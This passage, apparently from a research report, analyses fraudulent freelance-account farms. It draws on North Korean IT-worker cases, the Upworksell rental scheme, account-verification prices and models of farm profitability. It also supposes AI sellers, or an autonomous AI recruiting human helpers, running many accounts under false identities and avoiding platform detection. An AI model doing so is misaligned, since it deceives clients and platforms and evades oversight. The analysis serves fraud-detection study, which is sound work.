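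$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{T+F} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{T}{T+M}$$

where $T$ is the number of farmed accounts the detector flags, $F$ is the number of honest accounts it flags by mistake, and $M$ is the number of farmed accounts it misses.

Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are farmed, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 9,000 farmed accounts and 9,900 honest ones. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only about 48% because honest accounts outnumber farmed ones 99 to one. A platform that closed every flagged account would therefore close more honest accounts than farmed ones.

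Precision also depends on how common farming is. The table shows results for the same detector on three platforms with a million accounts each.

| Share of accounts that are farmed | Farmed accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The number of accounts a platform closes isn't enough to calculate its recall, the share of farmed accounts it catches. If a platform closes 9,000 farmed accounts, it may have caught 90% of 10,000 or 10% of 90,000. If it closes more accounts this year than last year, its detection may have improved or farming may have grown.

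Precision is easier to estimate than recall, because staff can inspect a random sample of flagged accounts, as Facebook's did to check SynchroTrap. Appeals are a rougher guide, because an honest seller has more reason to appeal than an operator with hundreds of spare accounts. On Upwork, 30% of appeals succeeded, so the share of all suspensions that were mistaken is probably lower than that.

To measure a detector's recall, a platform needs a list of farmed accounts compiled without that detector. The study that compared writing styles on criminal forums had such a list, made up of pairs of accounts that shared an email address.

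Police records might let a freelance platform estimate its recall, the share of farm accounts it catches. Suppose police seize a broker's records of 871 accounts (a number from a real case), and the platform had already closed 600 of them (an invented number). Its recall for that broker's accounts would be 69%. This figure would apply only to farms similar to those the police find, which may underrepresent careful operators.

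### North Korean remote workers

The best-documented large-scale users of false worker accounts are North Korean software developers, whose government has them take remote jobs under other people's names and hand over most of their pay. UN sanctions bar other countries from giving North Koreans work permits, and US sanctions bar Americans from paying them, so the developers have to hide who they are.

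Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, report on breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). According to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), North Korean IT workers look for jobs on Upwork, Freelancer.com and Fiverr, and also apply directly to companies. Each worker has a target of at least $10,000 a month, and those abroad earn about that on average. Some keep only 5% to 10% of their earnings. Greig (2026) reported in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that the leader of one group in Russia was responsible for making sure workers met their targets.

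MSMT estimates that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, a little less than the year before. It estimates that in early 2025, 1,000 to 2,000 of them were abroad and another 450 to 1,200 were in North Korea. A UN panel estimated in 2023 that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad.

The estimates of total income and of the number of workers are barely consistent. At $10,000 a month each, 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, and only the top of that range reaches the bottom of the income estimate. Either there are more workers than MSMT counted, or they earn more than $10,000 a month on average. Because the estimates are so uncertain, nobody can calculate what share of the workers' accounts the platforms have closed.

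Court cases give firmer figures for single groups. Most involve a *laptop farm*, a home or office where a helper keeps employers' computers running so that workers abroad appear to log in from the United States. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024) describes one that Christina Chapman ran from a house in Arizona. A judge later sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty*. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* covers a similar case. The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) summarizes an indictment that followed in Ohio in October 2026.

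| Case | Identities | US companies affected | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | More than 60 | More than 300 | At least $6.8 million |
| Two helpers sentenced in 2026 | At least 80 | More than 100 | More than $5 million |
| Ohio indictment | – | More than 70 | About $3 million |

The number of identities is a poor guide to income. The workers connected with Chapman had fewer identities than those in the second case but reached about three times as many companies and earned more. Each of their identities was involved with about five companies on average.

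The schemes also lasted a long time. The Ohio scheme ran from 2019 to July 2025, according to InternetUA's *США викрили мережу фіктивних IT-працівників КНДР, які проникали в американські компанії* (2026). MSMT found that a group of North Koreans in Laos had freelanced for one American software company for eight years. This is strong evidence that a false identity can last for years with a satisfied client.

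A scheme that lasted six years isn't evidence that a typical account lasts that long. Investigators can study only the schemes they discover, and a scheme that runs for years leaves more traces than one that fails in its first month. Operators can also keep a scheme running by replacing closed accounts. The closure rate, meaning the chance that a working account is shut down in a given month, could therefore be high even in a scheme that lasts six years.

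### How investigators found the accounts

The FBI's *Application and Affidavit for Seizure Warrant* (2024) describes an investigation that grew from one helper to hundreds of accounts. In August 2019, agents interviewed a person who had let a North Korean developer use an account on an American freelance platform. The developer also paid the helper $100 a month for each laptop kept at the helper's home.

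The investigators later identified hundreds of email and payment accounts. In 2022, judges allowed them to search many of the email accounts, where they found messages in Korean about using other people's identities to register on freelance and payment platforms. In December 2023, they reviewed a payment company's reports of suspicious accounts and concluded that 387 of the accounts were probably North Korean.

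Much of the evidence came from records that contradicted each other. An account holder might claim to live in Sri Lanka but send the money to a Chinese bank. One supposed graphic designer had invoices for software development, and a website that referred to a man although the identity card showed a woman. The FBI attributes such mistakes to teams that share identities and don't coordinate their stories.

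Payment records also helped link worker identities. One account received $1.08 million in 14 months from 38 companies, for work done under 38 names. In June 2023, someone logged in to it from an internet address in South Korea. About five minutes later, someone logged in to a second account from the same address, and the payment company's device fingerprints for the two logins matched. The second account had received $706,653 for work done under 23 names. Investigators could therefore connect up to 61 worker identities by linking the two accounts.

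A freelance platform might never have seen this connection, because the 38 companies could have found their workers in many different places, but the payment company saw where the money came together. This part of the case applies well to AI sellers, since their operator also has to collect the money from all the accounts.

Payments to many names going into one account aren't proof of fraud. The affidavit treats one person with one or two jobs as the normal pattern for freelancing, but an honest agency with many members wouldn't fit that pattern either. The conflicting documents are therefore important evidence. The FBI needed only probable cause to seize the money, not proof that all 387 accounts were North Korean. It also had no full list of such accounts, so it couldn't calculate how many others it had missed.

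Finding the accounts also didn't recover most of the money. Six of the nine accounts in the affidavit had received about $3 million for suspected freelance work and still held $426,000, or 14% of that. The rest had gone to banks or other payment accounts. The platforms hold earnings for two or three weeks before a payout, which would have trapped much less than 14% of several years' income. An operator that withdraws regularly can therefore lose its accounts and keep most of its past earnings.

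Some detection depends on human limits that an AI may not have. According to the FBI, North Korean workers often take more jobs than they can handle. They concentrate on the best-paid ones and collect wages from the others until those employers fire them. An AI could work on all the jobs at once, so its clients would have less reason to complain about missed deadlines.

An AI might trigger other warnings sooner than a person would. ClearanceJobs' *DOJ Reveals U.S. Companies Unwittingly Hired North Korean IT Workers* (2024) lists warning signs such as staying logged in for a whole day and working several thousand hours in total. An AI that never logged out would reach 3,000 hours in about four months, while a person working 40 hours a week would need almost a year and a half. These signs will become less useful as more honest freelancers let AI assistants run overnight.

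The list also includes several accounts logging in from one address, similar identity documents, and high ratings from clients who share a payment account with the seller. These are signs of a common operator, so they are useful whether a person or an AI does the work.

### The Upworksell accounts

The closest known case to a farm of freelance accounts is Upworksell, a website run by a Ukrainian named Oleksandr Didenko. FBI agent David Booth's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant* describes how the site sold and rented accounts in other people's names, including accounts on freelance platforms in California and Pennsylvania and on another platform abroad. In 2023, a customer could rent a freelance account for $80 a month.

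Didenko's site was public, and its contact address led investigators to an email account that also appeared in Didenko's US visa application. In Didenko's email, they found a spreadsheet listing about 871 identities and the accounts that belonged to each. CyberScoop's *Ukrainian sentenced to 5 years in prison* reports that Didenko had created more than 2,500 accounts on freelance, payment, email and social media sites, or about three per identity.

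Identity checks had not stopped this business, partly because many of the people were real. Booth found photographs of people holding their identity document and a handwritten sign with the date, which platforms often require as proof that the applicant is present. Booth concludes that these people probably knew what they were taking part in. Booth also found scripts with answers to the questions one platform asks in its video check. Customers could pay extra to have someone with good English appear in interviews with clients.

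Other identities were stolen. Within five months, one customer ordered three payment accounts in the name of the same Texas-born US citizen, and the payment company opened all three on the basis of Ukrainian passports. The first two passports had different photographs but identical signatures. A system that compared each new document with earlier ones would have had a good chance of catching the second forgery.

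Employers' checks had a similar weakness. E-Verify, the US government's system for confirming that someone may work in the country, compares a worker's details with official records. But Booth notes that it can't compare the photograph on a driver's license with the one the state has on file. A worker using a stolen name and number could therefore pass even if the photograph on the license didn't show the person whose identity was stolen.

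One victim of identity theft learned of it when a company that had never hired them sent a laptop to their home. The victim alerted another company, which fired the impostor. Someone who willingly rents out their identity has no reason to alert companies, so accounts with willing owners should be harder to discover than accounts in stolen names.

Platforms caught some of the accounts. Booth mentions screenshots of conversations about account suspensions in Didenko's project-management software. But the spreadsheet alone doesn't show how many of the 871 identities had working accounts at any one time.

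Didenko's income is rough evidence that many of the identities were idle, closed or already sold. If each had been rented for $80 a month, Didenko would have received almost $70,000 a month. The three payment accounts that investigators examined received about $920,000 from July 2018 to May 2024, or about $13,000 a month. Didenko also accepted cryptocurrency, which may not be in that total.

Polish police arrested Didenko in May 2024, and American officials seized the website the same month. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, a US court sentenced Didenko to five years in prison in February 2026, and he agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. Didenko's customers had found work at 40 American companies.

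Didenko collected rent and fees for the 871 identities, while his customers did the work and received the pay, so no single operator earned 871 incomes. MSMT counts at least 300 North Korean workers among the customers, so if they had used all the identities, they would have averaged at most about three each. MSMT attributes far fewer than a thousand accounts to any single worker. In late 2024, one North Korean was running at least 12 false personas in Europe and the United States, and used some of them as references for others.

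The case does show that a central supplier can expose many otherwise separate accounts. Investigators also linked Didenko to Chapman because a customer had asked Didenko to send a laptop to Chapman's house. MSMT reports that the arrest caused widespread disruption and workers soon lost jobs with at least two American companies because they could no longer access Didenko's laptops.

The trade in accounts continued without Didenko. According to MSMT, it grew in 2024 and 2025 from individual sellers into organized networks of brokers in Ukraine. When the brokers began to run out of new people there, they looked in Poland and the United States. An AI company or agent that wanted to rent accounts could therefore probably find a supplier, but it would compete with other buyers for the limited number of people willing to rent theirs out.

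### How North Korean workers use AI

The workers use AI for much of the deception. MSMT reports that they use it to create profile pictures and write job applications. Files that appear to come from one group contained invented résumés and model answers to interview questions. SecurityWeek's *Fake IT Workers Funneled Millions to North Korea, DOJ Says* describes an indictment of 14 North Koreans who allegedly used AI-generated credentials along with stolen identities.

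More recent reports suggest that the workers now also use AI in live interviews. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, June 2026) reported that the security firm Nisos had infiltrated a group that did this. That October, the US Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organization and accused their networks of using AI tools to help generate and move millions of dollars, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026).

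In all these reports, people operate the accounts and use AI to seem more convincing, not to replace themselves entirely. The reports are therefore only indirect evidence about a farm in which AI does all the work, but they suggest that a good profile picture, a fluent application and even a successful video interview are becoming weaker proof that the named person is there.

AI hasn't removed the need for physical help. The group that Nisos infiltrated still used a laptop farm in the United States. In June 2025, the FBI raided 21 suspected laptop farms in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, according to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025). In September 2026, agents took action at more than 40 homes in Texas, as part of operations that seized 187 computers, according to The Korea Herald. Both cases average fewer than seven computers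 per site, so a large operation needs many addresses and helpers.

An AI freelancer could avoid this difficulty. Employers send laptops to remote staff, but a client who orders a logo or a spreadsheet needs only the finished file. The raids are therefore much better evidence about long-term remote jobs than about small freelance projects. An account used for small projects would still have to pass the platform's identity checks and receive money.

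### What a false account costs

Researchers can also judge a platform's defenses by the price of false accounts. If a platform makes these accounts hard to create, the people who sell them have to charge more. Researchers can observe the prices without knowing how many false accounts exist.

Many websites text a code to a new user's phone to check that a person is registering. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index, launched in December 2025, of what vendors charge to receive these codes on someone else's behalf. The index covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that introduced it.

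In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute Japan's high price to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. The average price for LinkedIn, where many freelancers present themselves to clients, was $0.11 worldwide.

Paying for a phone verification doesn't always produce a verified account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of phone number, since many platforms block numbers that don't come from an ordinary phone company. If each attempt cost $0.26 and the buyer also paid for failures, a successful verification would cost about $1.24 from the worse vendor and at most $0.29 from the better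 one.

This test of whether a platform can keep false accounts out at registration is one of the few with a known number of attempts. Judging by the vendors' failures, defenses stopped up to 79% of the first vendor's attempts and less than 10% of the second's. The share of false accounts a platform stops can therefore vary a great deal with the vendor. The test doesn't show how many of the accounts survived their first month.

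A freelance account that can receive money costs far more than a text message. MSMT puts the average price of an identity package from Ukrainian brokers at $120 to $160. A standard package includes verified accounts on freelance platforms, LinkedIn, Payoneer and PayPal.

| What the buyer gets | Price for one | Price for a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message verification in the US | $0.26 | $260 |
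| Identity package with verified accounts | $120 to $160 | $120,000 to $160,000 |
| Rented freelance account (Didenko, 2023) | $80 a month | $80,000 a month |

The package costs roughly 500 times as much as the text message. The two aren't equivalent, since the package covers several websites and includes remote access to a computer. But most of what it adds is tied to a real person's identity, so the price difference suggests that identity checks are a much greater obstacle than phone checks. The checks do turn some people away. MSMT reports that workers who can't create or rent a verified account usually look for jobs on Telegram or Discord, where they can avoid verification.

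Prices also respond to demand. In the month before a national election, a Telegram verification cost 12% more on average, and a WhatsApp verification 15% more. If thousands of AI operators started buying freelance accounts, prices could rise even if the platforms did nothing, because there would be more buyers for each person willing to provide an identity.

An $80 rent is less than 1% of income for a North Korean worker who earns $10,000 a month. The AI newcomer in the earlier example makes only $56 a month when clients accept 80% of its work, so it would lose $24 after paying the same rent. The established AI seller would keep $540 of its $620. Identity checks that barely affect the North Koreans could therefore make many AI accounts unprofitable.

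### Sellers that need other people's bodies

An AI seller needs no wages, but this gives it only a small advantage over the North Koreans, because some of them keep as little as 5% of what they earn. Their operations depend less on low wages than on people who can show a face, sign for a parcel or open a bank account.

A person who runs a thousand AI sellers has one face and one set of identity documents, and needs 999 more of each to give every account a separate owner. An AI acting on its own has neither, so it would need a helper to open even its first account. Unless it started with some money, it would have to recruit that helper before it had an account to earn their pay. It might get accounts through a broker instead, but the broker would then control its access to them.

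Helpers can be cheap. Between February and December 2023, Didenko sent one in Virginia 16 payments that totaled $2,030, and most of them were for $100. A helper is also a possible witness, however. Suppose each helper has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the operation in a given month, whether through a mistake, a dispute over pay or a visit from the police. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ helpers does so is

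$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

The chance that at least one helper is exposed is about 1% for ten helpers and 63% for a thousand. These figures use an invented risk per helper, but the chance grows with the number of helpers whatever that risk is. One exposed helper might lead investigators to only one account if that person knows nothing about the others. In the FBI's investigation, however, the first interview came before agents identified hundreds of accounts.

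The Record quotes the Justice Department's view that the North Korean scheme "would be much more difficult to execute without" people like Didenko. An AI would probably need such people even more, since a North Korean developer can at least appear on camera or meet a broker in person.

The comparison may still overstate the danger to an ordinary AI farm. The FBI pursues North Koreans because their pay supports a weapons program, and some of the workers also steal. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) mentions their probable role in several attacks on cryptocurrency businesses. The police would have less reason to spend five years investigating an operator whose AIs delivered acceptable logos, so the platforms would have to do more of the investigating themselves.

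They would have some of the same evidence to look for. However the operator gets its accounts, it has to keep track of which name, documents and payment details go together. Didenko kept this information in a spreadsheet, and anyone who obtained it could find every account it listed.

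## Why a thousand accounts do not earn a thousand times as much

The argument's last premise is that the incomes of many accounts add up. Simple models show how far the total can fall short of that sum when the accounts compete for work, when one closure leads to others, and when closed accounts are expensive to replace. The numbers in the models are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Accounts that compete with each other

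Suppose clients award $J$ equal jobs a month and $M$ rival sellers compete for them. An operator adds $N$ accounts that are just as attractive to clients as the rivals. If every seller has the same chance at every job, the operator wins

$$J\,\frac{N}{N+M}$$

jobs. The table compares a large market with a small one.

| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs a month | 10,000 | 100 |
| Rival sellers | 50,000 | 500 |
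| Jobs a single account wins | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jobs a thousand accounts win | 196 | 67 |
| Jobs they would win if income were proportional | 200 | 200 |

A single account wins a job about every five months in either market. In the large market, a thousand accounts win very nearly a thousand times as many, or about 200 jobs a month. In the small market they win only about a third as many, and they could never win 200 because clients offer only 100 jobs a month.

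A farm's percentage loss from competing with itself is roughly its share of all sellers, which is 2% in the large market and 67% in the small one. Each new account also adds fewer jobs than the one before. In the small market, the thousandth account adds about a ninth as many jobs as the first but costs just as much to run.

New accounts are usually less attractive to clients than their rivals. If an account without reviews is only a quarter as likely to win a job, a thousand of them would win as many jobs as 250 ordinary sellers, which is 50 in the large market and 33 in the small one. A thousand times what one such account would win alone in the small market is 50 jobs, so the farm loses a third of its potential income there to competition among its own accounts. It would lose two thirds if its accounts were as attractive as their rivals. Weak accounts therefore earn much less, but their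 income grows more nearly in proportion to their number.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports figures from two of Freelancer.com's most popular categories, internet marketing and programming in the web language PHP, over 240 days in 2023. About 283,000 sellers sent 5.8 million bids on 114,000 jobs, and the average seller won 0.11 jobs. This works out to about 31,000 contracts, so clients hired someone for only about a quarter of the jobs, and about one bid in 190 won.

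Most of these sellers bid rarely, so an operator's share of the bids matters more than its share of the accounts. Freelancer.com let free members send six bids a month, while a "Plus" subscription for $8.95 allowed 100. Such limits give an operator a reason to open several accounts, which Upwork's rules do not.

If a thousand Plus accounts used all their bids, they would send 100,000 a month on top of the existing 725,000. With average luck they would win about 470 contracts, compared with about 540 if income rose in proportion to the number of accounts. Competition would reduce the operator's contracts by only about an eighth. The low win rate would limit income more, since a single account would win just one contract every two months.

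The operator couldn't avoid the overlap by giving each account its own jobs, because clients posted only about 14,000 jobs a month in the two categories. That is enough for about 140 accounts to bid on 100 different jobs each. Any more accounts would have to bid against the others or move into different work.

Total client spending on the platform also limits what the accounts can earn. Galdin and Silbert report that Freelancer.com's clients paid a little over $130 million in the 2024 fiscal year. A thousand accounts that each earned as much as the established seller in the earlier example would take in about 15% of that.

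### What happens when more sellers arrive

The model assumes that extra bids don't create extra jobs. Galdin and Silbert's data on small coding jobs support this. After ChatGPT's release, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 3%. Each application's chance of winning therefore fell by 55%. ChatGPT may also have changed the demand for coding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra applications, but it shows no sign that clients hire more people because more apply.

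The number of jobs can even fall while most sellers stay. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that ChatGPT reduced the number of bids on online labor markets by 16.8% and the number of jobs by a larger percentage, so competition for each job increased. If jobs in the large market fell by 25% and rivals by 16.8%, the thousand accounts would win 176 jobs instead of 196. So an operator can't assume the market will stay the same size while its own copies improve.

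A currency crisis provides better evidence for proportional scaling. The Russian ruble lost about half its value against the dollar between early 2014 and early 2015, which made freelance work paid in dollars much more valuable to Russians. *The Ruble Collapse in an Online Marketplace* (Horton, 2021) studied the effect on a large freelance platform that paid in dollars. The number of Russians applying for jobs in a given week more than tripled, but their chance of winning with each application didn't change, and their wages barely fell.

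The market could absorb them because Russians made up only 1.4% of hired workers at the start and 2.4% at the end. This share grew less than the number of active Russians did, so the total may have grown somewhat less than proportionally. But the episode suggests that a group can expand a great deal without lowering its own pay if it remains a few percent of the market.

The Russians were separate people with different skills and work histories, whereas a thousand accounts run by the same AI may all offer much the same service. Most of the growth also came from people who hadn't been active before. Those already active worked only slightly more, presumably because their time was limited. An AI seller has no such limit, so its operator has less need of new accounts to do more work.

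### Closures that happen together

Suppose an average account has a 5% chance of closure each month. The effect on a thousand accounts depends on how the closures are connected.

| Connection between closures | Average accounts lost in a month | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Each closure is independent | 50 | Practically zero |
| All accounts survive or close together | 50 | 5% |
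| Any detection exposes all the others | Practically 1,000 | Practically 100% |

If accounts close independently, the operator can expect to lose about 36 to 64 of them in most months and can plan for it. If they all survive or close together, perhaps because they depend on one broker, the operator loses either nothing or everything in a given month, and has a 54% chance of getting through a year without losing them all.

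If any detection exposes the whole farm, each additional account puts all the others at risk. The chance that $N$ accounts survive the month is

$$0.95^{N}$$

which is 60% for ten accounts and 49% for 14. For a thousand it is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. To have a 90% chance of keeping a thousand accounts for a month, the operator would have to reduce each account's risk from 5% to about 0.01%.

Even if the platform could only sometimes link the accounts to each other, the operator would lose many more of them. If one closure in a hundred led the platform to the rest of the farm, the operator would have a 39% chance of losing all thousand accounts in a given month. If each detection exposed only a group of ten accounts, the operator would lose about 400 accounts a month instead of 50.

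Twitter's 2013 crackdown on fake accounts shows that many accounts can be closed together. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues investigated 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts. They bought about 121,000 and found patterns in the names and in how the merchants' software filled in the registration form. These patterns exposed several million more accounts, and Twitter closed 95% of those the merchants had registered. When the researchers then ordered another 14,067, Twitter suspended 90% of them before delivery.

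But the merchants recovered quickly. Two weeks later, Twitter had suspended only 54% of the accounts in a new order. Fake Twitter accounts were cheap to replace, typically costing around $40 per thousand according to MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013). A thousand freelance accounts would be much harder to replace, because each would have to pass an identity check and win clients.

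Platforms also leave many suspicious accounts open. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) studied 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found that social media companies had acted on only 19.7% of the accounts it identified as fraudulent. A 5% monthly closure rate could therefore be too high for a platform that seldom looks for farms, and much too low for one that has just found a pattern many accounts share.

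### What it costs to replace an account

The *replacement cost* is everything a closure costs the operator, including setting up a new account, the income lost while that account builds a reputation, and any money the platform withholds.

Setup is likely to be the smaller part of the cost of replacing a closed account. The identity packages described earlier cost $120 to $160. The newcomer who halved its price to get its first reviews lost $232 a month. If the closed account would have earned $300 a month, each month spent rebuilding a reputation leaves the operator $532 worse off. Including a $140 package, the total would be about $940 if rebuilding takes six weeks and about $1,740 if it takes three months.

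Even if identities were free, each new account would still have to build a reputation. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have established one. An operator that replaces a closed account has to go through this again, however good its AI is.

AI may be making reputation matter more. After Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes cover letters, Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a seller's reputation and a client's reply rose by 22%, while the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%. Total hiring didn't change, so the shift probably helped established sellers at the expense of new ones.

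Sellers also ask high prices for established social media accounts. In the 2024 study, the median asking price was $298 for an Instagram account and $755 for a TikTok account, while a new Twitter account bought in bulk a decade earlier cost four cents. The platforms and years differ, and buyers may pay less than the asking price, but a gap this large suggests that followers and history are worth far more than the registration.

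### The most profitable number of accounts

An operator that replaces every closed account immediately makes a monthly profit of

$$P = N\,(w - hK)$$

where $w$ is the net income of a working account, $K$ is the replacement cost and $h$ is the closure rate.

A larger farm probably loses a greater share of its accounts, because the platform has more chances to notice a shared device, phrase or payment. The simplest way to model this is with a straight line:

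$$h = h_0 + aN$$

Here $h_0$ is the closure rate for a very small farm, and each additional account raises the closure rate of every account by $a$.

Suppose a working account earns $300 a month, which is between the newcomer's $56 and the established seller's $620. Replacing it costs $900, or slightly less than the six-week estimate. The closure rate starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points for every hundred accounts, so $a$ is 0.0005. The profit is then

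$$P = N\,(255 - 0.45N)$$

| Accounts | Monthly closure rate | Profit per account | Total monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $255 | $255 |
| 100 | 10% | $210 | $21,000 |
| 283 | 19% | $128 | $36,000 |
| 567 | 33% | $0 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 55% | –$195 | –$195,000 |

Profit peaks at about 283 accounts, where each one makes half the profit of a single account. Above about 567 accounts, the farm loses money. At 567, the platform closes a third of the accounts each month, so the average account lasts three months and earns just enough to pay for its replacement. A thousand accounts bring in $300,000 a month, but replacing the ones that the platform closes costs $495,000 a month.

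If $a$ is zero, the closure rate stays at 5%, every account makes $255, and a thousand accounts make exactly a thousand times as much as one. If $a$ is a tenth of the assumed value, a thousand accounts make $210,000, or 82% of the proportional amount. In the model, a large farm's profit therefore depends on how much easier it is to detect than a small one. That is hard to measure, so the model doesn't prove that large farms fail.

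Replacement cost matters almost as much. If each closure cost $300, the most profitable farm would have 950 accounts and make about $135,000 a month. At the three-month estimate of $1,740, it would have about 122 accounts and make only $13,000 a month.

The straight line is clearly wrong for very large farms, since it gives a closure rate above 100% beyond 1,900 accounts. It may also be wrong for small ones. Facebook's SynchroTrap, for example, acted only on groups of more than 200 accounts. With a detector like that, the closure rate might stay at 5% up to 200 accounts and then jump. A farm of 200 accounts would then make $51,000, which is more than the straight-line model allows, but the operator could lose everything by growing slightly larger.

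The formula also uses averages, which don't show the risk of linked closures. At a 5% closure rate, replacing accounts costs a farm of a thousand an average of $45,000 a month, whether the accounts close independently or all together. But if they close together, about once every 20 months the operator has to pay $900,000 and find a thousand new identities at once. If it can't, it goes out of business, even if its average profit looks healthy.

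Finally, the formula treats each account's income as fixed, although accounts in a small market take work from each other. Suppose the farm has 500 rivals and its income per account falls in proportion to the jobs each account wins. The most profitable size then drops from 283 accounts to about 148, and the peak profit from $36,000 to about $18,000. With 50,000 rivals, competition among the farm's own accounts would hardly change either figure.

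### When many operators have the same idea

A single operator would stop at 283 accounts, but independent operators might not. Herley and Florêncio (2008) explain why in *A Profitless Endeavor*, a study of phishing (the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords and money). They compare phishing to fishing in open waters. A single owner of all the boats would stop adding more once another boat would reduce the total profit. Independent fishermen don't bear the losses they cause others, so more keep arriving until fishing pays the average fisherman no more than another job would.

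The replacement model has the same structure. If many people each ran one AI account, and the platform became stricter as the total grew, anyone could profit by joining while there were fewer than 567 accounts. People would therefore keep joining until nobody made a profit. If they stopped at half that many accounts, they would make $36,000 a month between them.

Cheaper AI would help operators only briefly. Herley and Florêncio argue that a tool that makes phishing easier benefits the first people to use it, but then attracts so much extra effort that the advantage disappears. In the large freelance market, suppose each of the 10,000 jobs leaves the seller $100 after the cost of doing it. If keeping an account open costs $10 a month, sellers can keep opening accounts until there are 100,000. If the cost falls to $5, the number can rise to 200,000. The average account breaks even in both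 cases, but wins half as many jobs in the second.

Prices may also fall. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a freelance market in which AI agents bid for work or train to improve their skills. When agents could see previous winning prices, they undercut each other. Late in the simulation, winning bids averaged 61% of the client's budget across several versions of the market, compared with 71% when prices were secret. An operator could stop its own accounts from undercutting each other, but it couldn't control other sellers' accounts.

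The comparison with phishing has limits. A satisfied client may come back with more work, whereas a victim's stolen money is gone. The comparison fits better when AI sellers do bad work, because a disappointed client may leave the platform, which means fewer jobs for all sellers. Herley and Florêncio also rely on economic theory and flaws in surveys of victims, not observed earnings, to infer that phishers earn little.

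The trade in Twitter accounts offers some direct support. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the 27 merchants together took in between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year from several million accounts. That is an average of $4,700 to $17,000 per merchant before costs, although many also sold accounts for other websites. This market was easy to enter, and its merchants earned little from it. Freelance accounts are harder to create, which should keep some competitors out but also raises costs for those who stay.

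### How copies could do better

One advantage AI copies have over a thousand unrelated newcomers is that they can share what they learn. If one copy discovers which proposals win contracts, the operator can update the instructions for all the others in minutes. In the simulation by Chiu and colleagues, agents instructed to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead won about 1.5 times the market share of agents running the same model with standard prompts.

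Better proposals help an account less when its competitors have them too. In the small market, two thirds of the sellers would belong to the farm, so better proposals would mostly help its accounts win jobs from each other. In the large market, nearly all the extra jobs would come from rivals. Shared learning therefore raises income most where adding accounts already works well, though part of the gain disappears if rivals adopt the same methods.

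Copies can also specialize. Suppose the large market consists of 50 separate fields, each with 200 jobs and 1,000 rivals. If all thousand accounts entered the same field, they would win 100 jobs. If the operator put 20 accounts in each field, they would win 196, the same as in the undivided market. Specialization can prevent most of the loss from competition, provided that the AI is good at many kinds of work and not just, for example, making logos.

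The simulation results are consistent with this. Chiu and colleagues measured how unequally jobs were distributed among 100 agents using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 1, when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and fell to 0.24 with 64 types, because different agents could build reputations in different fields. The agents in this test made random choices and competed as individuals. The researchers left out computing costs and secret cooperation between agents, both of which would affect a real account farm.

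Replacing accounts could become cheaper as well. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, point out that platforms often require something for each account, such as a phone number, that can actually serve several. If the shared item costs $r$ and serves $m$ accounts, and each account has further costs of $c$ that it can't share, the cost per account falls from $r + c$ to

$$\frac{r}{m} + c$$

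In 2013 and 2014, for example, a separate phone verification code for each Google account cost $0.14, and other expenses added about half a cent per account. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42 but could verify at least five accounts. Someone who assumed that every account needed its own code would therefore overestimate the cost of a large group of accounts by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

The saving would be much smaller for freelance accounts, because most of their replacement cost comes from the time needed to earn a reputation. If the operator could spread the $140 setup cost over so many accounts that it became negligible, the replacement cost would fall from $900 to $760. The most profitable farm would then grow from 283 accounts to about 345, and its monthly profit would rise from $36,000 to about $45,000.

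Sharing also leaves evidence that links the accounts. In the Google data, 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers that served five or more accounts, and a platform that records phone numbers can look for such groups. An operator may therefore save on setup but lose more accounts when the platform finds one of them. The platform can also limit sharing. Maleki and colleagues calculate that a limit of three accounts per number would have removed the saving at the higher SIM price, without raising the price for someone who needed only one account. Fiverr has a stricter rule, which allows only one account per payout method.

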